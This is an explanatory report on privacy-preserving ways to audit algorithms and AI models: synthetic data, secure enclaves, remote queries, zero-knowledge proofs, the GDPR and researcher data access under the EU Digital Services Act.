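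Synthetic data generators tend to keep the strongest relationships between columns, such as that between age and marital status, but may lose weaker ones involving race, which an audit depends on. If race becomes almost unrelated to the columns the model uses, the model's predictions will look equal across groups. The large artificial gaps were probably an especially hard test, because race in those cases depended on the model's prediction, which combines many columns in a complicated way. But the generators also did poorly on most measures when the gaps were small and real.

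*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that synthetic data can be less accurate for some groups than for others. The researchers used nearly 490,000 US census survey records, with about ten times as many White people as Black people. They compared the share of people with each pair of characteristics in the synthetic and real data, and scored the difference from 0 (identical) to 100. Every generator was less accurate for Black people than for White people. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the AIM method had an error of 2.9 for White men and 8.6 for Black men.

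Noise explains only part of this. A version of AIM without privacy protection still had errors of 3.2 and 12.0. A generator has fewer examples of a small group to learn from, and it may select relationships that suit the majority. Training a separate generator for each group helped more when privacy protection was weaker. It reduced AIM's error for Black men from 8.2 to 4.4 at $\varepsilon = 10$, but only from 8.6 to 8.1 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

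Andrey and colleagues didn't simulate an audit, so their results don't show how much an auditor would misjudge a gap. Their explanation about small groups can't fully account for the earlier failures, because more than half of the people in the recidivism data were Black. Together, the two studies suggest that an auditor can't trust synthetic data just because they resemble the real data on average.

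### A more favourable result for synthetic data

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, got much better results with a different method, designed for auditors whose data don't include race. Suppose a bank's file contains savings, occupation and loan decisions, while a census table contains occupation and race. The method uses the shared column, occupation, to combine the two into artificial customer records with all four characteristics.

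The researchers tested this on three public datasets about income, reoffending and credit, each covering 1,000 to 45,222 people. They split each dataset into two files with one column in common, built synthetic records from the two files and used those records to audit a model. For the reoffending data, the best version matched the real data's racial disparity to three decimal places on two fairness measures. For income, the smallest errors were 0.002 in the ratio of positive predictions for women and men, and 0.003 in the average odds difference by race. The results for age in the credit data were less accurate. CTGAN, one of the generators that failed in Zaccour and colleagues' tests, did worse on most measures even though it was trained on complete records.

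The method depends on an assumption about the shared column, which in its simplest version is that people with the same occupation have the same distribution of savings and loan outcomes, whatever their race. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of White clerks but only 50% of Black clerks, because the Black clerks have less savings. If three quarters of clerks are White, the synthetic data would show 65% approval for both groups. The method would erase the part of the disparity that occupation doesn't explain, which may be what the auditor most needs to find.

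The assumption evidently did little harm in most of these tests, but a real auditor couldn't check it without records that contain both race and savings. Both files also came from the same dataset, so they described the same population. A bank's customers may differ from the people in a census, and Ramineni and colleagues say that the method still needs testing on data from separate sources. The method also doesn't guarantee privacy, because it copies combinations of characteristics in the same proportions as in the real files. It may be useful for a first check when nobody has recorded race, but it doesn't give a company with complete records a good reason to offer synthetic ones instead.

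### What totals cannot explain

Noisy totals are the most reliable of the altered forms for measuring a gap, but they don't show why it exists. Suppose an employer's tool advances 44% of men and 26% of women, an impact ratio of 0.59. The tool may be penalising career breaks. Or it may advance 50% of all applicants for one job and 20% for another, with 80% of men applying for the first job and 80% of women for the second. In that case, women and men have the same chance of advancing in each job, and the overall gap comes entirely from which job they apply for.

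The auditor could test that explanation by asking for totals by job. But the groups would be smaller, so the noise would distort their totals more, and the auditor would have to suspect already that the job matters. With individual records, an auditor can compare similar applicants, try several explanations and notice patterns nobody had thought to ask about. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, found the cause of the bias in the extra-care software by comparing patients' illnesses with their scores and costs.

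Zaccour and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations publish aggregate statistics as a minimum and also give auditors controlled access to complete, real records, including through tools for analysing them remotely.

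## Secure enclaves and other ways to analyse data without receiving it

An auditor can analyse a company's complete, unaltered records without taking a copy away. In a clean room, approved people examine the records in a computing environment that someone else controls. In a remote query system, the auditor writes code, the company runs it on the records, and the auditor gets only the results. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data hidden from the machine's operator.

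Suppose an employer holds 10,000 job applications, including the applicants' ethnicity, and a software company holds the model that scored them. An auditor wants to know whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

| | Clean room | Remote query | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sees | Real records | Invented records, then approved results | Invented records, then approved results |
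| Who runs the analysis | The auditor, on the host's machine | The company | The enclave, once all parties approve the code |
| Can the auditor's own test data stay secret? | Usually not | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | People can remember or copy what they see | The company could change the data, the code or the results | The inputs may be false, and the hardware or software may have flaws |

A clean room suits an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. Someone reading real applications might notice that the tool rejects people whose CVs are scanned images, which nobody would have thought to ask about. The inspection room in the Anthropic copyright case worked this way, and so will the secure environments of the European Health Data Space. But the auditor sees personal data and so takes on the legal duties that come with it. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure &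 Private Auditing* adds that clean rooms often delete the data and code after a fixed period, so other researchers can't easily repeat the study. The criticism is sound, although OpenMined is a non-profit that develops a rival method.

OpenMined's method uses a free program called PySyft. The company gives the auditor mock data, which are invented records with the same columns as the real ones. The auditor writes code, tests it on the mock data and submits it with an explanation. If the company approves the code, it runs it on the real records and returns the answer. Mock data can be misleading. If the invented applications all state an ethnicity but a third of the real ones don't, code that worked in testing may fail or drop those applicants without warning.

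### Remote queries at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

The largest published test of this method on social media came out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after a gunman killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. The alliance wanted outsiders to be able to study whether recommendation algorithms promote extremist content. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, the project's first phase ended in November 2023. OpenMined installed PySyft at LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion, and four outside researchers queried logs of how users interacted with the recommendations. The software added noise to the results within a privacy budget that each company set.

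The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, using data that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that highly suggestive videos got no disproportionate boost. The researchers also found that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly.

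The British trial showed that a company can answer useful questions about its algorithm without handing over its logs, and with less legal work than a data transfer would need. But it involved only four researchers and two willing companies, too few to support the case study's conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. The trial also used data about videos, which are much less sensitive than chatbot conversations, and according to the case study, PySyft was not ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help.

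### How an enclave audit works

In a remote query system, the company controls the computer. A dishonest employer could change the auditor's code, or simply invent the answer. An enclave is meant to prevent this, and it also lets several parties combine secrets that none of them will show the others. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that would work as follows in the hiring case:

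1. The employer, the software company and the auditor agree what to calculate and write the code, using mock data and a mock model.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of the software would produce a different fingerprint. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key unique to that chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the key. This signed statement is called an attestation.
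4. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. It also checks that the attestation is fresh, by including a random number that the processor has to repeat.
5. The employer encrypts its applications and the software company encrypts its model, using keys that only this enclave can unlock. They then send both to the enclave.
6. Once every party has approved the code, the enclave runs it. The processor keeps everything in memory encrypted.
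7. The enclave sends the selection rates for each ethnic group to the parties who agreed to receive them, and shuts down.

The fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which software it belongs to. The best solution is to publish source code that anyone can build into a program with the same fingerprint. Otherwise an auditor can tell that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does.

This is difficult when the code itself is a trade secret. The software company might want to hide how its model works, and the auditor might want to hide how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would contain basic operations such as adding and multiplying, but none that can send data over a network. The hidden code could do complicated calculations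 on the applications but couldn't send them to the software company's server.

All the parties must trust the chip's manufacturer, which could defeat the enclave's protections by leaking its signing keys. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can check them. The parties must trust that the cloud company and the manufacturer won't collude against them, and that the software in the enclave has no serious bugs. The auditor must trust the employer to supply genuine applications, and the employer must trust whoever reviewed the code to have noticed anything that would reveal an individual applicant.

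### Two trials with language models

In 2024, OpenMined tried an enclave audit with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The setup used an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip with this kind of protection, in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute provided five rows from a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran the model on the questions and returned the results to the researcher who had started the test.

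The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reviewing and approving. Beers and Toner give a longer time of under two hours for the evaluation once the model and data were in the enclave. The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a calculation. It involved no secrets, and the researcher could see the model's full design. A large audit with many changes to the code would probably be slow, since five questions took about half an hour.

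In a second trial in 2026, Google DeepMind put a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave with one H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators wanted to keep their prompts secret because a developer that sees them, even by accident, may end up training on them, which would inflate later scores.

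In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google write that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. But according to the technical paper, the evaluators could not inspect or check all the code that handled their prompts, because Gemini needed some of Google's proprietary functions and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system either, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

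These gaps matter because the evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from Google. An enclave protects its users if the cloud company has no reason to collude with the chip maker, but here Google both ran the cloud and owned the model. Google probably had little to gain from stealing a few test prompts in a pilot it was about to publicise. But an auditor investigating whether a developer had hidden a serious fault would be wise to use another company's cloud and a separate attestation service.

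The paper gives neither the number of prompts nor the model's scores, so it shows that the arrangement can run but not that it led to a better audit. Participants from Google, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons helped write the paper. Still, the pilot went well beyond the 2024 trial, which did not achieve the central goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

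Flash Lite is also small enough to fit on one chip. The largest models run on many chips, so an enclave would have to cover every chip and encrypt the traffic between them. Encryption itself slows the chips by less than 5%. The 2024 team warned that even the timing of the traffic could reveal something about a model's design. NIST is now working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

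### Whether the data and the model are real

Attestation proves which code ran, but not that the employer supplied all its job applications or that the software company supplied the model it sells. An employer could delete the records of 200 rejected minority applicants before encrypting the file, and the enclave would run the correct code on incomplete data and produce a wrong result.

The auditor can test for missing records. Suppose some applicants give the auditor copies of their applications, and the agreed code checks inside the enclave whether each one is in the employer's file. If the employer has left out a random share $f$ of all applications, the chance that all $k$ known applications are still there is

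$$P(\text{nothing missing}) = (1-f)^k$$

If 5% of applications are missing and the auditor knows of 60 that were submitted, the chance that none of those 60 is missing is under 5%, so the auditor would very probably notice. But this assumes that records are deleted at random, and an employer hiding discrimination would choose which ones to delete. The 60 would therefore have to include many rejected minority applicants, who are the hardest people for an auditor to find without the employer's help.

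The code can check the model by scoring the old applications again and comparing the results with the scores the employer recorded at the time. If they differ, either the model has changed or someone has altered the records. This check works best when the employer and the software company are separate, because they would have to collude to fake a match.

Checking which model a public service uses is harder with a chatbot, because its answers vary. The developer could run the public service in enclaves too, so that each server could attest which model it was using. WhatsApp already uses enclaves to process messages for some AI features, but to protect users' privacy rather than to help auditors.

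Beers and Toner say that future versions of OpenMined's system could include ways to stop companies from deleting a model's logs or swapping one model for another. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described four levels of confidence in an audit. At the highest level, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, neither of the top two levels was technically or organisationally feasible yet.

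### What the results reveal and who approves them

An enclave hides the records while the code runs, but the results can still reveal a person's data, for example if the code averages the salaries of a group with only one member. The code's reviewers have to catch such cases, as they do with remote queries. Automatic limits also help. In a British government pilot on sharing data between countries, the enclave combined totals from two sites, added Laplace noise with $\varepsilon = 1$ and hid any result below five, according to the Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025).

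Each question also needs approval, and a company that holds that power can use it to avoid embarrassment. An employer might allow a question about overall selection rates but refuse one about applicants who took parental leave. Beers and Toner acknowledge that companies could reject any question in every use of OpenMined's system up to the time they wrote. They argue that privacy and trade secrecy are no longer conclusive excuses for refusing access, and that laws should now require companies to cooperate with important research. OpenMined lists their research centre at Georgetown University among PySyft's early supporters, so they aren't entirely disinterested, but they are right that software can't make an unwilling company cooperate.

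An audit contract could limit the problem without a new law by listing the acceptable grounds for refusal, setting a deadline for each decision and letting the auditor publish the questions that the company rejected. It should also specify who receives the results, because the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe lets the parties send them to only one side, and a company that received them first could be tempted to suppress them.

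### TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment

TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment (VCE) shows how much an auditor's experience depends on how a company runs such a system. TikTok offers it to non-profit groups that want to study public posts under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* (Alvarado Rincón, Denkovski et al., 2025) describes two stages. In the first, researchers can look at up to 5,000 records a day, but only from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and they can't download anything. In the second, they submit a program that searches all the available public data. TikTok reviews the program and, if it approves, emails a link to the results, which must be totals or other summaries. This second stage is a remote query system, although people usually call the VCE a clean room.

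Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, got access in January 2025 and hoped to monitor TikTok before Germany's election that February. It received no results files during those two months. TikTok gave no estimate of how long the organisation's queries would take and no way to track them. The whole team had to share one login, and TikTok did not answer its request for more. The organisation's access later stopped working without explanation, apparently because TikTok had revoked it.

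The group also criticises the design, because researchers who see only totals can't tell which posts TikTok has left out, combine individual posts with data from other platforms, or follow up a surprising result by reading the posts behind it. The group found the account search too basic to investigate fake political accounts, though it says TikTok has since improved some of these features and the documentation.

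In *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)*, Democracy Reporting International argues that TikTok's restrictions are disproportionate for public posts. TikTok has reason to be cautious, because public posts can reveal people's politics or health, and a bulk copy makes it easier to search for such people. But TikTok gives academics individual posts through a separate tool, and academics and non-profits must both show that they can protect the data. It is hard to see why a non-profit with security as good as a university's couldn't keep the posts safe too.

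KInIT, a Slovak research institute, had similar trouble. Its *When Research APIs Close the Door* reports that it asked for the academic tool but got the VCE, which at first rejected its password and then went offline for days. KInIT's *Exploring TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)* reports that manual reviews last days or weeks and that the system provides no error logs when a program fails. Without logs, a researcher may have to guess at the mistake and wait for another review.

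TikTok also promotes an enclave tool called ManaTEE, which can prove that a particular test ran on a confidential AI model. The company could use similar technology to show outside researchers that it had run their programs unaltered, but this would not fix the delays or the missing posts.

### Attacks on enclaves

An enclave's protection also depends on the quality of its software. Before WhatsApp launched its enclave system for AI features, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in it, including eight that attackers could have used to get around the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has far more security engineers than a typical employer or audit firm, so smaller organisations will probably make such mistakes too.

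People with physical access to a server can also attack its enclave. Trask and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that a cloud company could not read the data even by physically inspecting the computer's memory. In autumn 2025, several academic teams published attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves that needed physical access to the server but only cheap equipment. One attack could recover the secret keys that a processor uses for attestation, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine enclave. Intel and AMD replied that their products don't claim to resist physical attacks of this kind.

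The main danger comes from someone who works in the data centre or controls it, because an ordinary remote hacker can't use these methods. A developer's own building is therefore a poor place for an enclave that holds an auditor's secrets. The parties can reduce the risk by choosing a cloud company that has no stake in the audit, and by asking where the machine is and who has physical access to it.

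### Proving a result without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the information that went into it. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, because the protection comes from mathematics. An audit could work like this:

1. The software company publishes a commitment to its model. This is a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the model, but the company can't later find a different model that matches it.
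2. The auditor specifies a calculation, such as the difference between two groups' selection rates.
3. The company does the calculation and generates a proof that the committed model produced the result.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof. If the company has cheated, the check will fail with near certainty.

Generating the proof takes far longer than the calculation itself, but choosing a measure of fairness that is easier to prove can save time. *FairZK* (Tianyu Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary information about the people it scores, so the company doesn't have to prove a separate result for each person. Generating the proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds, which the researchers estimate is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

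A network of that size is large enough for many hiring or credit tools, so under six minutes is a practical amount of time. But an upper limit on the gap is less informative than a measurement of it. A limit of 3 percentage points shows that the model is fairly even-handed, but a model with a limit of 30 points could be very unfair or almost perfectly fair. The auditor also doesn't learn what causes any gap.

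Proving things about language models takes much more computation. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* that they could generate a proof for a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 test prompts would take 104 days on the same equipment. Newer methods and more chips can shorten that, but a model running in an enclave could answer the same prompts at close to normal speed.

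Like an attestation, a proof doesn't show that the company uses the committed model on real applicants. To show that, the company would have to attach a proof to each real decision, or let the auditor compare a sample of decisions with the committed model's outputs. If the calculation uses the employer's records, the proof doesn't show that those records are true.

### Whether the GDPR still applies

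Using an enclave does not remove the employer's duties under the GDPR. The applications are still personal data, and running an auditor's code on them is still processing, even if no human reads them. The employer therefore has to meet the usual conditions, including a lawful basis and, for data on ethnicity or health, an Article 9 exception. The same applies to remote queries and zero-knowledge proofs, because the employer has to process the records to produce the answer.

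An enclave can make those duties easier to meet. A company that relies on legitimate interests has a stronger case when the auditor sees only totals. It also helps the company meet the GDPR's requirements on security and data minimisation if the analysis runs in an enclave. An American university could use an enclave in the EU and receive only totals that identify nobody, which would probably avoid the rules on sending personal data abroad. If the enclave were in the United States, those rules would apply to the applications sent there.

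An auditor could be a joint controller without ever seeing an application, even though totals that it can't trace to anyone are not personal data in its hands under *EDPS v SRB*. In 2018 the EU Court of Justice held that an organisation running a Facebook page was jointly responsible for the data Facebook collected from visitors, because it had helped to decide whose data Facebook would process and why. The organisation had received only anonymous statistics. An auditor that chooses which applicants to study and writes the code does something similar. It should therefore agree in writing with the employer who will inform applicants and answer their requests.

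An enclave might also help with the AI Act's Article 4a, which lets an employer process ethnicity data to look for bias but forbids giving other parties access to it. The employer could put its records in an enclave it controls, and the software company could add its model. Neither the software company nor the auditor would see anyone's ethnicity. The employer could reasonably argue that it had given nobody access, but the provision is new and also forbids transmitting the data to others. A cautious lawyer would want guidance from a regulator before relying on that argument.

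## Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

An enclave doesn't help an auditor if the company refuses to take part. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) can compel some companies to give data to researchers they did not choose. Its extra duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of designated services at 28. They include Google Search, Facebook, TikTok and X, and ChatGPT was added in August 2026.

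In October 2025 AlgorithmWatch, the non-profit that had abandoned its Instagram study four years earlier, used the DSA to request data about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search, and how many read the summary and stay on Google. AlgorithmWatch argues in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that the summaries could take away the web traffic that pays for journalism. It also reports that several summaries named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor in September 2025, four months after he had left office. Outsiders can find such errors by running searches, but they need Google's logs to learn what users do after reading a summary.

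### Three routes to a platform's data

The DSA provides two kinds of access for researchers and a third for auditors whom the company hires.

| | Public data | Non-public data | Yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article of the DSA | 40(12) | 40(4) | 37 |
| Who examines the service | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | An audit firm that the company chooses and pays |
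| Who handles the request for access | The company | The regulator | The company, which must cooperate |
| What they can see | Material that is already public, often in bulk | Data the company holds, for one stated project | All data relevant to the audit |
| What they study | Systemic risks in the EU | Systemic risks in the EU and measures against them | Whether the company meets its DSA duties |

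Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. Those rights include media pluralism, so AlgorithmWatch's question concerns a systemic risk.

A researcher who wants public posts applies directly to the company, which may offer a searchable library or let the researcher's software retrieve the posts. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and protect the data, but doesn't have to belong to a research organisation. AlgorithmWatch couldn't use this route because Google doesn't publish its users' clicks.

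An auditor under Article 37 could see the click data, because the company must give its auditors access to all relevant data and to its premises. The auditors' fee may not depend on the result. But they check whether Google has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks of a new feature before launching it, so Google could pass without anyone measuring how much traffic newspapers had lost. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information first. The companies' own risk assessments can also be hard to obtain. In a decision on X's assessment, the European Ombudsman (2026) criticised the Commission for relying on a general presumption that such reports should stay secret.

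AlgorithmWatch therefore needed Article 40(4), which covers non-public data.

### Who can become a vetted researcher

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, lists seven conditions. Each researcher must show that they:

1. belong to a research organisation
2. are independent of commercial interests
3. have disclosed who funds the research
4. can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data
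5. need the data for the period they request, and are asking for no more than the project justifies
6. will study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them
7. will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time

Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to the summary, only researchers at academic institutions can apply for access, but the legal definition is wider. It covers any body whose main goal is scientific research, if it is non-profit or has a state-recognised public interest mission, and the DSA's preamble mentions civil society organisations. A civil society organisation such as AlgorithmWatch can therefore argue that it qualifies, but a commercial audit firm almost certainly can't.

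Researchers can apply from outside the EU, but they must apply separately for each platform. A team comparing Google's summaries with Bing's would have to apply twice.

### From the application to the data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* sets out the procedure for researcher access. AlgorithmWatch had submitted a request about chatbots and the European elections on 17 February 2024, the day the DSA became fully applicable. But the regulation didn't take effect until 29 October 2025, more than a year after the elections.

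Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA and vets researchers. Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base, but only the latter can make the final decision. AlgorithmWatch applied in Germany, but Google's EU base is in Dublin, so the German assessment is preliminary and the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides. Most of the designated services have their EU base in Ireland, and Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply in their own country first.

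The application must describe the data and explain why the project needs them. AlgorithmWatch could ask, for example, for the daily number of German searches that displayed an AI Overview and the share that led to a click on an outside website. If similar figures were available elsewhere, such as estimates from web analytics firms, AlgorithmWatch would have to explain why they weren't good enough, and the regulation allows poor quality as a reason.

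If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request, which is a formal demand for specified data by a specified date. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

The coordinator chooses how the researchers will receive the data and isn't bound by the company's suggestions. For daily click totals, an ordinary file transfer would probably do. For individual search histories, the coordinator could require a secure processing environment, run by the company or a third party. Each researcher must then have a personal login, which teams using TikTok's clean room for public posts don't have, and enough computing power for the project. The company must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data. Google, for instance, would have to explain what it counts as a click. The company may not forbid standard analytical software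 or set its own deletion dates unless the reasoned request allows it.

A company can ask the coordinator to change the request only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. Google, for example, might argue that daily figures would reveal too much about its business and offer monthly ones. The coordinator then considers how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the chosen access method already prevents it. According to the delegated regulation, commercial considerations may justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal.

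If the company disagrees with the coordinator's decision, it can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The researchers join only if the coordinator invites them.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Coordinator issues a reasoned request or explains its refusal | 80 working days after the application |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days after receiving the request |
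| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days after that decision |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days after the company asks |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days after it begins |

If every step took the full time allowed, the process would last almost eight months. It can take longer, because a coordinator may extend the first deadline if it gives reasons and a new date, and the regulation sets no maximum.

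Either side can also go to court. The law firm Matheson advises that a company which believes a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to challenge the reasoned request itself in Ireland, within a short time limit. Researchers have fewer options than companies. If the coordinator refuses their application, the regulation gives them no amendment stage or mediation, so they must apply again or sue. The coordinator can also withdraw access from researchers who no longer meet the conditions.

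### Who carries the GDPR duties

A reasoned request solves the company's main problem under the GDPR, which is finding a lawful basis for disclosure. According to the delegated regulation's preamble, the request creates a legal obligation to share the data. Google therefore couldn't refuse on the grounds that its users had never consented.

According to the preamble, the rules also satisfy the GDPR's Article 9 exception for substantial public interest, which would let a company share special category data. A preamble is not binding by itself, so a court could disagree. The case for disagreeing would be strongest if a request covered, for example, millions of people's health searches.

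The researchers have to find their own lawful basis. The regulation points them to a public task or legitimate interests, plus an Article 9 exception if they want special category data. The duties divide roughly as follows:

| Duty | Who carries it |
|---|---|
| Lawful basis for handing over the data | Company, which can rely on the reasoned request |
| Lawful basis for analysing the data | Researchers |
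| Assessing the risks of the research | Researchers |
| Setting the safeguards | Coordinator, after considering what the researchers propose |
| Legal arrangements for sending data outside the EU | Company, after the coordinator has flagged the need |
| Judging whether anyone broke the GDPR | Data protection authority |

The company may not add its own privacy conditions to those in the reasoned request. Companies have often cited users' privacy when refusing researchers, and if they could add conditions, they could make the data useless without formally refusing.

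The arrangement leaves the researchers with some legal risk. A coordinator can consult the data protection authority before approving a project, but it doesn't have to, and the authority can still investigate afterwards. Guidance from the EDPB could reduce that risk, but its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, have no section on researcher access. They cover subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and the protection of minors.

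AlgorithmWatch would avoid most of these duties if it received only totals, and Google's legal obligation would cover the work of producing them.

### What happened to the first requests

AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have announced a decision on its request. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its access as a vetted researcher, but this is almost certainly a mistake. They link to AlgorithmWatch's press release about the investigation, in which its head of tech research says the organisation is "today requesting data from Google". On 16 September, Weller told a conference in Hamburg that the coordinators had not yet approved any application.

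The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said then that nobody had obtained access yet but that regulators were getting closer, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. No approval seems to have become public since Weller's talk either, and one should be easy to notice because the coordinator has to publish an overview of it.

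Forty-nine is a small number for a law that covers more than two dozen of the world's largest online services. Before the procedure began, 116 researchers had answered the Irish regulator's survey about their plans and needs. One early applicant's experience helps explain the low number.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an application they made with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how influencers and livestreams on TikTok had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the Commission was already investigating TikTok over. They asked for public posts that they could not get reliably through TikTok's research tool, and for non-public material such as user reports and internal moderation rules.

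Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish authority, refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. The team worked full time at two Dutch universities, but the authority found that they had not proved their status as researchers because their documents were not in one of its official languages. It also found that they had said too little about their independence, their security measures, their reasons for wanting the data, and how they would publish without exposing personal data. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment turned out to be a non-binding opinion.

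Some of these problems should disappear as researchers learn the rules. Applicants can have contracts translated, and the Irish regulator published guidance in February 2026, though too late for the first applicants. The amount of preparation required is a more lasting obstacle. Goanta and Iamnitchi had used security plans like those that had won them research grants. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A large university employs such people, but a small non-profit may have to pay for them before it knows whether it will get any data.

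Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that the standard should be high, because the research is meant to expose some of European society's most serious weaknesses, for example in its elections. That is a good reason to be strict about data that someone could use to manipulate voters, as privacy is for individual search histories. Both reasons are much weaker for daily click totals, so coordinators could ask for less proof of security and decide requests like AlgorithmWatch's faster.

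The paper also points out that vetted researchers can't share the data with anyone outside their team. Journal reviewers therefore can't repeat the analysis, which makes the findings harder to defend if the platform disputes them.

### Public data and the case against X

Access to public data began earlier, in 2023, but researchers have struggled with that too. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin reported inconsistent application forms, stalling by platforms, and poor data in the first year. According to Bruns's summary of the talk, the institute's project tracking applications shows that few have succeeded so far, while many have failed or are still under review. The project relies on voluntary reports from researchers, so it can't give an exact acceptance rate.

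The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers adequate access to data, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, and limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long. Its terms also barred researchers from scraping public posts.

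The decision matters beyond X because it shows how the Commission reads the law. Platforms can't use high prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their location or affiliation, or ban scraping by contract, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains. In 2021, Facebook relied partly on such a ban when it objected to AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study. That would be harder today if qualified researchers collected only public posts, but the feeds of the study's volunteers could also include posts visible only to a person's followers.

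In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failures, after rejecting an earlier version. X promised free access through its programming interface and faster decisions, and an outside body will check its progress, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. The board of national coordinators had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, so it is too early to say whether researchers will get better data.

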